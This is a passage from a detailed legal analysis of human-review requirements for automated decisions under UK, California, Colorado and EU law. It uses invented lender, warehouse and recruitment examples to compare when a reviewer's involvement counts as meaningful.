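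Such remedies also depend on a regulator that follows up complaints. In June 2026, Computer Weekly reported in *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* that critics had threatened the ICO with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints. The accusation concerned data protection complaints in general, but an applicant whose lender ignores a request for review would have to use the same system.

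### The invented lender in Britain

The clerk's 20-second reviews fail both the ICO's test and WP251's because the clerk sees only the score. The score is also a form of profiling, which counts against the lender under Article 22A, so the refusals are very probably solely automated in Britain too.

The lender may continue automating its decisions, with or without the clerk, because British law no longer requires it to show that automation is necessary. But it now owes a specific explanation to every applicant it refused and to the 700 it approved, since nobody reviewed the approvals either. To write these explanations, it would need the kind of information it never gave the clerk.

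Suppose the lender keeps the clerk, who now spends 15 minutes on each of the 60 refusals closest to the cut-off, 15 hours in all, but still clicks through the other 240. Article 22C would give only those 240 applicants a right to human review, because a person has already decided the other 60 cases. The lender would have to record which applicants belong to which group, and might find it simpler to offer the safeguards to all 300.

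The lender may lose this permission if its software reads bank statements and treats disability benefit payments as a sign of risk, because it would then arguably be using health data. Under Article 22B, it would need either explicit consent covering all the personal data it used, or a substantial public interest as well as the contract. If it had neither, it could lawfully refuse those applicants only after a meaningful human review of each file.

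## California: the privacy regulations and the law on automated dismissals

California has no general ban on automated decisions, but it has two tests for human involvement. To meet the first, a reviewer must analyse the software's output. This test is in regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a 2018 law that gives people rights over the personal data businesses hold about them. Businesses that automate significant decisions must comply with the regulations from 1 January 2027. To meet the second test, a reviewer must find support for the output. This test is in Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), a law on disciplining and dismissing employees that takes effect on 1 July 2027.

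### Three parts of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the regulations, and the state approved them on 22 September 2025, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), ADMT is technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The word "substantially" suggests a matter of degree, but the agency defines the phrase as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to exist, a reviewer must:

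1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision,
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

For example, a landlord's software might rate prospective tenants from 1 to 10. A manager meets all three requirements if they know that a 4 means a high estimated risk of missed rent, compare the rating with the tenant's references, and can accept the tenant anyway. The second requirement is not met if the manager looks only at the rating, and the third is not met if company policy obliges the manager to follow it.

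The first requirement is less demanding than the ICO's draft guidance in Britain, under which reviewers should understand the system's logic. The manager has to know what a 4 means, but not how the software arrived at it.

If a reviewer meets all three requirements, the ADMT rules don't apply to the tool for that decision. The business then doesn't have to notify people in advance, let them opt out or explain the tool's logic on request. Human involvement therefore determines whether the rules apply, as it does under Article 22 of the GDPR, but in California a business without the required human involvement may still automate the decision if it fulfils these duties.

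The duties apply only to decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care. An earlier list included insurance, but the agency removed it. A separate California law, SB 1120, deals with health insurers' denials. Government bodies are not "businesses" under the CCPA, so a benefits agency has none of these duties.

If a business's reviewer doesn't meet the three requirements, its advance notice must explain what that person does, as well as how the business uses the output. Few businesses will want to tell customers that an employee glances at a score before approving it, so they have a reason to improve the review or abandon it. But a business that believes its review meets the requirements sends no notice. The ICO's recruitment findings suggest that many businesses would be wrong about this, and their applicants would have little chance of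 finding out.

### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The agency originally planned a much wider rule. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning that a person uses its output as a key factor. One example was a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor in a significant decision. That rule would have covered the landlord's careful manager if the rating weighed heavily in the decision, even if the manager also read many references.

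According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, businesses objected that the definition could cover nearly all common software, including spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution. The state's Chamber of Commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the California Privacy Protection Agency was exceeding its legal authority and encroaching on the work of the legislature and the governor. According to one comment the agency published, the draft regulated human decision-making even though the agency had the power to regulate only automated decision-making, and "automated decisionmaking" was a term of art from European privacy law.

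In May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace". It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus for now on a higher-risk use, one "without any human involvement", simplify compliance, and align the rule with those of other jurisdictions, though it might revisit the definition. Colorado's legislators chose a wider threshold.

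The argument from European law is weaker than it looks. Article 22 says "solely", but in SCHUFA the CJEU applied it to a score on which a human decision-maker "draws strongly", which is close to the "key factor" wording the agency abandoned. The agency also narrowed its rule by choice, without accepting that it lacked the power to go further. When a commenter argued that even "substantially replace" was too broad, the agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its responses to comments, that the CCPA does not limit it to "solely" automated decisions.

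Other commenters argued that the new version would let a business avoid the rules with minimal human involvement, which would do little against automation bias. Some said that businesses had already avoided New York City's law on hiring software this way. One proposal would have required reviewers to have enough authority, resources and time, and to receive a thorough description of the software's logic from its developer.

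The agency declined to add this wording. It replied that analysing the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it, and that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of the rules. This reply would help an applicant challenge a 20-second review, but it would have been more useful in the regulation itself, because a business's lawyers will read the three requirements first and none of them mentions time.

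Businesses asked the agency to narrow the rules further by replacing "relevant" information with "necessary" information, and by requiring only that a reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs, rather than review each one. The agency kept its wording but said that reviewers need not analyse "all" information. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the agency's board approved the package 5–0.

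### Opting out or appealing

A business that uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision must normally let people opt out. It must tell them about this right by the time it collects the data it plans to use, and explain how it would decide if they opt out. If someone opts out before the processing starts, the business must not start it. If they opt out later, it must stop within 15 business days.

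This goes further than the human intervention that the GDPR and British law provide, because people can avoid the automated decision altogether instead of objecting to a result. Its weakness is that they must choose before they know the outcome. A borrower who expects approval has little reason to ask for a process that may be slower, and may regret not asking if the loan is refused.

A business can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the automated system's output and have the authority to change the decision. They must analyse the output with other relevant information and consider whatever the applicant submits. The appeal must be easy to make and require minimal steps.

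The business, not the applicant, chooses between the two. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals, since people with a favourable result have no reason to appeal. Under that option, an applicant who wanted a human decision from the start gets one only after a refusal.

Two more exceptions leave some people with neither an opt-out nor an appeal. An employer or college need not offer an opt-out from software that it uses solely to assess applicants' ability to perform, if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. A rejected job applicant in California may therefore be entitled to an explanation but not to a human review, which a British applicant rejected by software could demand. Neither exception covers dismissal, so from January 2027 a business that automates dismissals must offer an opt-out or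 an appeal, even before SB 947 takes effect.

### The veto of SB 7

SB 947 was State Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt to regulate automated management. His first bill, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", passed in September 2025. According to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Bills to Watch in the Next Two Weeks* (2025), it required employers to give detailed advance notice whenever they used AI for employment decisions, including hiring. It also barred them from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers or deactivate their platform accounts.

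Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he shared the bill author's concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. He also found the restrictions too broad and said the bill did not directly address misuse.

McNerney's new bill did not require advance notice or cover hiring. It still covered deactivation when the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement analysed it for an April hearing (*SB 947*, 2026). Legislators then narrowed it repeatedly. The marked-up versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they limited notices to decisions based primarily on software and removed workers' right to sue for damages. A late amendment removed the bill's coverage of deactivation and independent contractors, and its ban on predicting workers' behaviour to make employment decisions.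 SB 947 would therefore not protect drivers like those in the Amsterdam cases if they worked as contractors.

The same amendment removed the requirement that the reviewer conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The final text requires only that a human "corroborate the decision".

The Assembly passed the bill 53–14 and the Senate gave final approval 28–10. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

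### Corroboration under SB 947

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to private and public employers. It covers any automated decision system, meaning software that produces a simplified output such as a score or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion. The employer's duties depend on how far it relies on that output:

| Reliance on the output | What the employer must do |
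|---|---|
| Sole | Not discipline or dismiss on this basis |
| Primary | Have a human corroborate the decision, and notify the employee |
| Less than primary | No corroboration or notice |

Legislators did not define "primarily", so this law has much the same difficulty as the "draws strongly" test in SCHUFA. An employer who wants to avoid the duties will say that the software was only one factor. But once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it complied. The Amsterdam judges took the same approach with Uber.

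The clause on the burden of proof appears to contain a drafting error. It applies when an employer used the software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", where one would expect "termination", since legislators had removed deactivation everywhere else. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift in dismissal cases, but that argument should probably fail because the rest of the sentence refers to termination.

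The reviewer may corroborate the output with the data behind it or with other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee. The employer may still act on other evidence, such as a supervisor's own account of misconduct.

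An employer that disciplines or dismisses an employee based primarily on software output must give the employee a written notice along with the decision. The notice must state that a human corroborated the output and name a contact for further information. The employee may also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The notice arrives too late to influence the review, and SB 947 does not require the employer to hear the employee first.

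The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but they can also seek punitive damages and an injunction in court. A union's collective agreement can waive the whole law if it does so explicitly and protects members from algorithmic management in other ways.

### Two kinds of reviewer

Suppose a warehouse's software reports that a packer was idle for 90 minutes a day and recommends dismissal. The packer was working, but their scanner kept failing. A reviewer who compares the report with the scan log will find the same 90 minutes without a scan. This confirms that the software added up the log correctly, but not that the packer was idle. An independent investigator would have to look beyond the log, and a short conversation with the supervisor might reveal the fault.

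Under the final text, the employer can argue that the log is enough, because it is "data that was collected or used to produce" the output. A court might reply that checking a report against its own source does not corroborate a *decision* to dismiss. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product and interviews. The advice is sensible, but the final text lists these only as things that supporting information "may include".

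In the packer's case, the CCPA reviewer would have to analyse the report and any other information relevant to making *or changing* the decision, which should include a record of scanner repairs. The SB 947 reviewer, by contrast, is instructed to corroborate, so they may stop looking once they find support. A long personnel file usually contains some, such as an old warning for lateness.

SB 947 is stricter when the reviewer remains in doubt. A CCPA reviewer who has analysed everything and is still unsure may follow the software, but SB 947 bars the employer from using an output if the reviewer finds no support for it. Under SB 947, an unexplained score therefore cannot justify a dismissal on its own. A stronger rule would combine this bar with the CCPA reviewer's duty to consider evidence on both sides. Many private employers will have to consider both tests, because SB 947 expressly leaves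 the privacy regulations in place for businesses subject to the CCPA.

### The invented lender in California

The CCPA exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so these rules might not apply to most of a real consumer lender's files. If no exemption applies to the invented lender, its clerk does not meet the second requirement, again because the clerk sees only the score. The lender is therefore using ADMT, and lending is on the list of significant decisions.

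From January 2027, the lender must give all 1,000 applicants an advance notice that describes the clerk's role. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal. If an applicant asks, it must explain the software's logic and how the lender uses the output.

The 75-hour review of the 300 recommended refusals would take those decisions outside the rules. The lender would still have duties under the rules, because the 700 approvals would have no human involvement. It would also have to notify every applicant, because it collects their data before it knows whom the software will recommend refusing. To avoid the rules completely, it would have to review all 1,000 applications properly, which would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each.

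An appeal system costs far less, since probably only some of the refused applicants would use it, and the lender would not have to offer an opt-out as well. The lender could also stop paying the clerk for the token reviews, which bring it no benefit under these rules and add an awkward paragraph to the notice.

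## Colorado: the right to meaningful human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets a refused applicant ask for a human review even if a human made the original decision, provided that software materially influenced it. A California business can exempt a decision from the ADMT rules by having someone properly analyse the output first, but that may not be enough to avoid a review in Colorado. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, the day California's ADMT duties begin.

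The Act replaced Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Mondaq's *Colorado's artificial intelligence law could be on the chopping block* reports that legislators had already postponed the older law from February to June 2026. The new Act is narrower. It omits the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programmes, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. It mostly consists of a duty to inform people about adverse decisions, a right to correct data and a right to a review.

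### When software "materially influences" a decision

SB 26-189 defines ADMT broadly, as technology whose output helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. But most duties apply only when the output materially influences a consequential decision. To do so, the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. Scoring, ranking, recommending and narrowing the options all count, as does "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

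That last phrase concerns the process more than the result. Suppose software ranks 80 job applicants and a manager interviews the top ten. Even if the manager might have picked the same ten without help, the ranking altered how the manager chose. An employer could argue that the outcome has to change, and the text supports both readings.

Legislators excluded incidental, trivial and clerical uses, as well as tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's explanation for a missed payment can do as much damage as a low score.

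Colorado's test depends on how much the output mattered to the decision, rather than on what the human did, as in California. The two tests give different results whenever a conscientious person uses a score, which is how a lot of lending and hiring works. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's and asks for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools stay outside the Act if a human retains full authority to decide. The threshold is significantly lower, but the proposed presumption would let an employer escape the Act by giving a manager authority that they never use.

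Colorado's law also covers more organisations than California's. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado's have no size limit and include nonprofits. Colorado adds insurance and essential government services to the list of decisions, and has no exception for hiring software. A rejected job applicant who would get no human review in California can therefore ask for it in Colorado. The Act still has large gaps. It exempts most organisations covered by federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers, and counts insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms as compliant.

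### What the reviewer must do and know

The right arises after an adverse outcome, which means a refusal, a termination or materially worse terms. Within 30 days the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and explain how to correct personal data and request a review. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision.

The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence". Legislators did not define primary evidence but contrasted it with the system's output. The term presumably means the material behind that output, such as payslips and bank statements in a loan application. The word "available" limits the duty, so a reviewer with a complete file may not have to seek more evidence, for example by calling a former landlord.

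The Act separately requires that the reviewer be trained, but it does not specify what the training must cover. More unusually, it also requires that the reviewer not "default to the system output". This is a direct attempt to forbid automation bias, but a breach is hard to prove, because a reviewer who agrees out of habit reaches the same decision as one who agrees after careful thought.

Finally, the reviewer needs access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. For a low credit score, those factors might be two missed payments and a short credit history, so the reviewer would know where to look. California only requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output. Colorado lets developers withhold source code and other trade secrets, but they must give deployers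 the system's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. The information should therefore exist, but nobody has to check that the reviewer understood it.

None of the five elements refers to time. The definition applies only to review after a decision, so a careful human decision does not by itself remove the right, although it would under Article 22.

The deployer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the legislators also left undefined. The word "extent" suggests that a business that can't afford a full review still owes a more limited one, but some will read the phrase as permission to refuse. An applicant who is refused a review can't sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the deployer 60 days to fix the violation. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190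 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

### The attorney general's August draft

By 1 January 2027, Attorney General Phil Weiser must adopt rules on disclosures and review. His office filed a first draft on 11 August, along with rules for a separate Chatbot Safety Act, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

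The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* require much more of the reviewer than the Act does. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer's expertise must match the seriousness of the outcome, so reviewing the loss of a home takes more expertise than reviewing a refused store card. Upper management must not steer the reviewer, who must also be protected from retaliation.

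ADMT "may not assist" in the review. Taken literally, this conflicts with another part of the draft, which lets a reviewer who finds a malfunction correct the software and rerun the decision. The sensible reading is that software may redo the original calculation but must not help the reviewer judge it. The reviewer may use a tool that only summarises or translates documents, because the Act does not count such tools as ADMT.

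The reviewer has to work out which kind of review could change the outcome. In one of the department's examples, a property company declines to renew a low-income tenant's lease because of recorded violations, although investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. The software never had that information, so checking it would not help, and the reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence. In another example, the tenant has a clean record and the data are correct, so the reviewer suspects a fault in the software and examines it.

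A third example is hard to reconcile with the Act. A shopper applies for a store card at the checkout and the software rejects the application. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and need not examine the underlying evidence. But the Act requires every reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence, even when the software worked as designed. The trade association NetChoice argued that a meaningful review evaluates the decision and its primary evidence, and need not audit the system's technical output. NetChoice wanted to lighten the burden on business, but its test would give this shopper a fuller review than the department's test does.

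Under the draft, a deployer that claims a review would not be "commercially reasonable" must prove it with specific evidence. The relevant factors include the harm, its reversibility, the deployer's size and the marginal cost. The draft presumes that a review is due when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, and the department treats the tenant's loss of housing as such a denial. The deployer can rebut this presumption only by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

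The deployer must complete the review and reply within 45 days, giving reasons specific to the evidence. Where possible, it must also suspend the decision in the meantime, which British law does not require.

### Two standards for influence

The Colorado Department of Law had not settled the threshold. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), it set out two definitions of a de minimis factor and asked which to adopt.

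Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant mainly because of unstable income and partly because of a poor score. Under Standard 1, the score counts, because a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental, not just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, the score may not count, because a factor has to be "substantial" and the officer's independent information about income may have played a significantly larger role.

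Both standards presume that a score materially influenced the decision if it concerns the applicant, the officer reviewed it, and the outcome is consistent with it. Under Standard 1, the deployer can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the officer recorded a judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, the deployer can rebut it by showing that the officer independently analysed substantial other information that supports the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis.

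Standard 1 is easier to check, because a log can show whether the officer wrote down a view before opening the score, but nobody can measure how much weight the officer gave the score. Standard 2 is close to California's test but adds that the score must have played only a minor part. SIFMA, a securities industry group, asked the department to adopt a strengthened version of Standard 2 in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules* (2026).

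### The October draft and its critics

The department's interim draft of 6 October adopts Standard 2, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The draft keeps the presumption. Besides showing independent review, a deployer may now rebut it with a consistently applied hard cut-off or other evidence from the time of the decision. The rules would still take effect on 1 January, although the department said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations come into compliance.

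Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". It applies to a trained reviewer who reaches the software's conclusion on independent grounds, so more accurate software would trigger it more often. This is a fair description, but a reviewer with independent grounds can rebut the presumption. The main burden on deployers is keeping the records to prove those grounds, which nobody else could keep.

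The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* favors a list of objective signs of human involvement, such as authority to review relevant information and to reject a recommendation. A reviewer might have this authority and never use it. Crenshaw also argues that the draft's rule on human review is too prescriptive because the Act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That description omits three of the five elements in the Act's definition.

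The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft rules a positive step but criticised provisions that deployers could use to evade their duties. EPIC's Kara Williams told the public hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". This concern has some basis in Standard 2, because usually only the deployer's own employee can say how much a score mattered.

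Better records would help. The August draft requires a deployer to record the evidence *available* to the reviewer. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a graduate student's comment on the October draft, requests records of what the human decision-maker considered. A deployer could meet the August requirement by recording a file the reviewer never opened, but that would not satisfy the comment's request.

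Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing complained about the tight timetable. Consumer lenders had warned in AFSA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026) that they might have two months or less to comply once the requirements were settled. Their concern is reasonable, since recruiting and training independent reviewers takes longer than writing a notice. The department said it might change the proposals again after the hearing, and the deadline for final rules is the day the Act takes effect.

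A lawsuit over the 2024 Act adds some uncertainty. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, filed it in April 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was on hold. xAI sued a month before the governor signed SB 26-189, so it would probably have to challenge the new Act as well to stop the right to review from starting in January.

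### When the lender's clerk does the job properly

The invented lender cannot use its clerk, who sees only a score, as a defence under either standard. All 297 refusals match the software's recommendation, so the presumption applies, and the clerk considered nothing else that could rebut it. Each of the 297 refused applicants may ask for a review. The other 703 applicants got loans, so they may ask for one only if their terms were bad enough to count as an adverse outcome.

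The standards give different results when the clerk reviews more carefully. Suppose the clerk spends 15 minutes on each of the 300 files, with the score in view, and again refuses 297. In 240 of these cases, the file alone would have led the clerk to refuse. In the other 57, the file is evenly balanced and the score tips the clerk towards refusing.

| Test | Refusals covered if the clerk sees only the score | Refusals covered if the clerk reads the whole file |
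|---|---|---|
| California | 297 | 0 |
| Colorado, Standard 1 | 297 | Probably all 297 |
| Colorado, Standard 2 | 297 | 57 |

Under Standard 1, the lender would have to show that the score had no more than a trivial effect on the 240, which is difficult when the clerk saw the score before forming a view. The lender could hide the score until the clerk has written down a view. Even then, the software chose which 300 files the clerk would read, so an applicant could argue that the software had already influenced the outcome. SIFMA wants the rules to say that sorting cases for human review is not material influence.

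Under Standard 2, the figure of 57 depends on the clerk's honesty. If a clerk learns that writing "the score decided it" entitles the applicant to a second review, the clerk has a reason to write something else.

If 30 refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the lender would have seven and a half hours of work. Where feasible, a second qualified person would need to do it, because the clerk should not review their own decisions. Even so, the lender would struggle to call that much work commercially unreasonable. If the final rules keep the store-card example, however, the lender might spend only a minute on each request, checking that the software worked and that the score was below the cut-off.

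Colorado's law is probably more important for lenders than the CCPA, because SB 26-189 lacks the CCPA's general exemption for financial data. It only lets lenders combine its notices with those that federal credit law already requires.

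## The EU AI Act and the platform-work directive: oversight as a duty

A refused borrower in Colorado has to ask for a human review, whereas the EU's AI Act requires the companies that build and use "high-risk" systems to provide for human oversight in advance. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines two groups of high-risk systems. One consists of stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The other consists of AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery.

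The EU's platform-work directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It requires human oversight and allows only a human being to suspend or end a worker's account.

### What the provider has to build

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

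This is a design duty, not a right to review, so a provider can breach it before the software has assessed anyone. It also gives companies less reason to add a token reviewer than the thresholds in the GDPR and the California regulations do.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. But this exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so most credit scores do not qualify.

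Under Article 14(4), the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results,
2. remain aware of automation bias,
3. interpret its output correctly,
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
5. intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

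The provider of software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 might warn recruiters that the scores are unreliable for people who have taken career breaks, and explain whether an 80 means an 80% chance of success or a place in the top fifth. Recruiters would also need a way to advance an applicant with a low score. If someone stops the software halfway through a batch, a safe state might mean sending the remaining applications to a recruiter as the fallback instead of counting them as rejections.

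The second item is the weakest. Colorado's law forbids reviewers from defaulting to the output, while Article 14 requires only that the overseer can stay aware of a "possible tendency" to do so. A line of text above each score might meet that requirement, even though recruiters may soon stop reading it.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For other systems, Article 14 does not set a number of reviewers or require anyone to check each result.

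Suppose a stadium uses cameras to identify banned fans, and each of two guards wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one false match in a hundred, but if the same lookalikes fool both guards, the second check will catch far fewer of the first guard's mistakes. Requiring the guards to check "separately" should at least prevent the second from just countersigning the first's decision.

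The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most. A lack of time to find a colleague, as when an officer is pursuing an armed suspect, would justify an exception for emergencies but not for whole fields of government. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 still prohibits the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

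### The deployer's staff

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define support, but an overseer could reasonably argue that it includes enough time.

Deployers may find it hard to prove that they have done this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observes that teams tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who holds a job, but not whether that person has been trained or has ever overridden the software.

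The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it uses the system. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Suspension in effect hands the whole caseload to human reviewers, since applications keep arriving and someone has to decide them. Article 26 does not expressly require the deployer to keep enough staff for this, so a company that has dismissed its caseworkers has a strong incentive to overlook problems with the system.

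### When the design and the staffing both fall short

Suppose the recruitment software shows only a number, and the employer assigns oversight to an untrained intern. The provider has breached Article 14, because even an expert could not interpret the number properly. The employer has breached Article 26 by choosing the intern. Neither can use the other's failure as a defence. Each faces a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

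The division is less clear in practice because the provider may leave some measures to the deployer. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the deployer's tasks include carrying out those measures, checking the input data and suspending a faulty system. A provider could sell a system that gives the same bare number, with an instruction that a trained specialist must oversee every result. The employer would have to comply, but the instruction should not excuse the provider if the specialist still can't interpret the number.

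Sometimes one company has both sets of duties. An employer that develops scoring software for its own use is both provider and deployer. A business also becomes a provider if it repurposes a tool for a high-risk use, for example by using a marketing score to refuse loans.

The Act gives rejected applicants little recourse. They can complain to the authorities and, for most systems on the Annex III list, ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a significant adverse decision. The Act gives them no right to human review or compensation, so they must rely on the GDPR or national law for those.

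### The delay, the guidelines and the standards

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The official justification is that the technical standards, the guidance and the bodies that will assess products were not ready. The law firm William Fry calls this defensible in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*.

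Systems already in use may avoid the duties for much longer. Under Article 111(2), a system that was on the market or in use before the new date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make oversight easier.

The guidance on oversight is also unfinished. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. The Commission accepted comments until 23 June and plans to issue separate guidelines on the duties themselves, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

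A technical standard could matter more to providers. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Standards bodies first planned to treat oversight together with logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft is mainly for providers and is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set how long a bank clerk should spend on a file.

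In the meantime, providers can consult the *Human oversight guideline*, an explanation of Article 14 by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA. The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 42105 also offers guidance on human oversight (DIN, *Information technology*, 2025).

### Can anyone measure effective oversight?

Critics doubt that the word "effectively" in Article 14 can make much difference. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that legislators rely on oversight to reduce risks although "there is no evidence that it actually works". One practitioner quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result. If nobody can measure effectiveness, neither a provider nor an authority can show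 whether the provider complies.

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course, but it can't show whether the overseer would notice a reason to press the button.

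A bank could get closer to this by planting 20 files with known errors among a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 15, the measured rate is 75%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. With 200 planted files and 150 catches, the range narrows to roughly 68% to 81%. At 15 minutes per file, the larger test takes 50 hours for a single reviewer, and the bank would have to repeat it after any major change to the software.

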